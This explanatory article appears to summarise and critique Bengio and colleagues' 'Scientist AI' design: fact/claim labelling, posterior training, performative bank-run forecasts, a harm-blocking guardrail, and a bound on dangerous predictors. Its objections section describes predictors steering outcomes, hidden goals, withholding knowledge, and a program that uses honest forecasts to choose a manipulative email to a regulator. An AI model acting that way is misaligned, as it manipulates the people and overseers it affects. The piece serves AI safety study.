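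Even with a fixed dataset, a system that learns to continue mostly human writing may imitate people who deceive others or seek power. Bengio and colleagues therefore want software to label every record as a fact or a claim. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. If a Flat Earth Society web page contains the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the dataset records only that the claim was there in 2025. The predictor must separately work out the probability that the claim is true.

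Users can then ask whether a drug is safe instead of what someone would write about its safety. To help the predictor learn the difference, a second model generates hidden facts that might explain the records, and it must include the possibility that a claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect true explanations to do well because a single fact, such as the drug damaging the liver, can explain reports from many doctors who never met.

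The predictor is trained to match the posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data and a set of starting assumptions by Bayes' rule. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time, and the only data is one toss, which landed heads. The probability that the coin is biased rises from 50% to 64%, and the probability of heads on the next toss is 76%. A predictor that outputs 76% has a training loss of zero, even if the coin is fair and the next toss lands tails. Unlike the Brier score or log loss, this loss does not penalise the predictor for uncertainty that the evidence cannot resolve. For most real questions, the exact posterior would take far too much computing to work out, so a trained predictor could only approximate it.

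The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own forecasts. Someone can ask it how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper announced 0%, and it should answer 20%. Separate, ordinary software then searches for a forecast that would remain correct after publication. It releases 40%, because announcing 40% would make a run 40% likely. If 10%, 60% and 90% would all remain correct, the software picks one using a written rule that auditors can inspect, such as preferring the forecast least likely to lead to harm. The newspaper still influences the bank, but people decide the direction of that influence when they write the rule.

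The table compares what each method would have the newspaper announce if the chance of a run is 30% when it announces nothing.

| Method | Best forecast | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 0% | Only the outcome |
| Brier score and a fine (k = 1) | 35% | An auditor who knows the honest forecast |
| Fixed pay and a fine | 40% | An auditor who knows the honest forecast |
| Charge for estimated error only | 40% | Many similar banks |
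| Two competing predictors | 40% | Predictors that do not collude |
| Score for unread forecasts only | 30% | Many days without a published forecast |
| Scientist AI | 40% | A good model of how readers react |

Nobody has yet shown how accurate a Scientist AI predictor would be. Bengio and colleagues argue that labelling the data removes no information, so the predictor could in principle do anything a language model can with the same data and computing power. But they specify what the labelling software must achieve without saying how to build it, and their guarantees of accuracy apply only as data and computing power grow without limit. Developers would also have to train the predictor from scratch, because the design rules out starting from an existing language model.

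### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training that never rewards influence could still produce a harmful predictor by accident. The software around the predictor therefore includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the risk of a specified harm and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would still raise that risk by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers.

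They prove that the probability of getting such a predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, measured at the loss level where that share is highest. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a trillion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

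The proof takes only a few lines, and the result is useful only if both numbers are small. Nobody can calculate either number directly. Finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss would show that their share is not small, but finding none would not prove that the share is small.

Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 people through 100 bad replies each, all of which the guardrail wrongly approves. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is doubtful because one flaw could cause all the errors. For example, a predictor that underestimated the harm done by flattery might approve all of those replies. Bengio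 and colleagues accept in the paper's appendix that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises.

The second number should be small because nothing in training favours harmful consequences. Bengio and colleagues make this precise by requiring training to stay the same when futures that were equally likely beforehand are swapped. In their example, a person starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the predictor's forecast of it, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could steer the person to +5 by saying 75% whenever they were to the left of it and 25% whenever they were to the right. Swapping left and right would turn this predictor into one that steers the person to −5, so a predictor that is unaffected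 by the swap cannot do either. But it could still steer the person back towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. The requirement therefore does not prevent steering towards a target that is the same in both versions of the future.

The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by missing data or from people misusing honest answers. It assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions. Even a perfect predictor would need a guardrail to keep a long series of answers safe, since many small increases in risk could add up.

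### Objections to Scientist AI

If the newspaper publishes the predictor's forecasts this year, next year's dataset may include events that those forecasts helped to cause. Bengio and colleagues allow this, as long as the results enter only as ordinary records in a new training run. The current predictor then has no incentive to shape its successor's data, but influence can still build up without an incentive, as it did for the bank whose higher interest rates made its default predictions come true. Labelling the model's forecast as a possible cause could help the next predictor detect this effect, but only if the bank sometimes charges the normal rate to borrowers it expects to default.

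Companies will also want to keep whichever predictor does best after release, which consequence-invariant training forbids. This rule is hard to enforce across a whole market, because customers who switch to the most accurate supplier are also selecting predictors by their results. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways manipulation could arise without anyone training for it. A company could still compare predictors on new events if it kept their forecasts secret until the outcomes were known, since secret forecasts have no effects, but it would learn less about how well the predictors work in public use.

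A more basic objection is that a powerful predictor might develop something like goals from its data alone. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier paper about Scientist AI, argues that such a system would probably form hypotheses about itself. The commenter adds that any mismatch between the system's model of the world and reality could produce the equivalent of persistent goals, even if the system had no hidden goals and never made an inaccurate prediction.

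Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can model agents without being one, just as a historian can explain a dictator's plans without sharing them. If the data suggested that a hidden agent was at work, an honest predictor would report this, and the guardrail would become more cautious. A predictor that secretly pursued a goal would have to depart from the posterior in a coordinated way, which training penalises and which they expect to be rare. This reply and the safety bound both depend on the untested claim that such departures are rare. They also admit that the predictor might hold beliefs it cannot put into words. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

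The last objection concerns what people would do with an honest predictor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the predictor as the foundation of a larger system, and the safety paper acknowledges that such a system may act as an agent. The paper proposes putting the agency in software that people can read and having the guardrail block harmful actions, but it leaves the safety of agents built this way to future work.

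Building one could be easy. In the car-recall example, a short program could list possible emails to the safety regulator, use the predictor to estimate how each would change the chance of a recall, and send the one that made the outcome easiest to predict. The predictor would only have provided honest estimates. The guardrail would stop the email only if its designers had listed an unnecessary recall among the harms to prevent.
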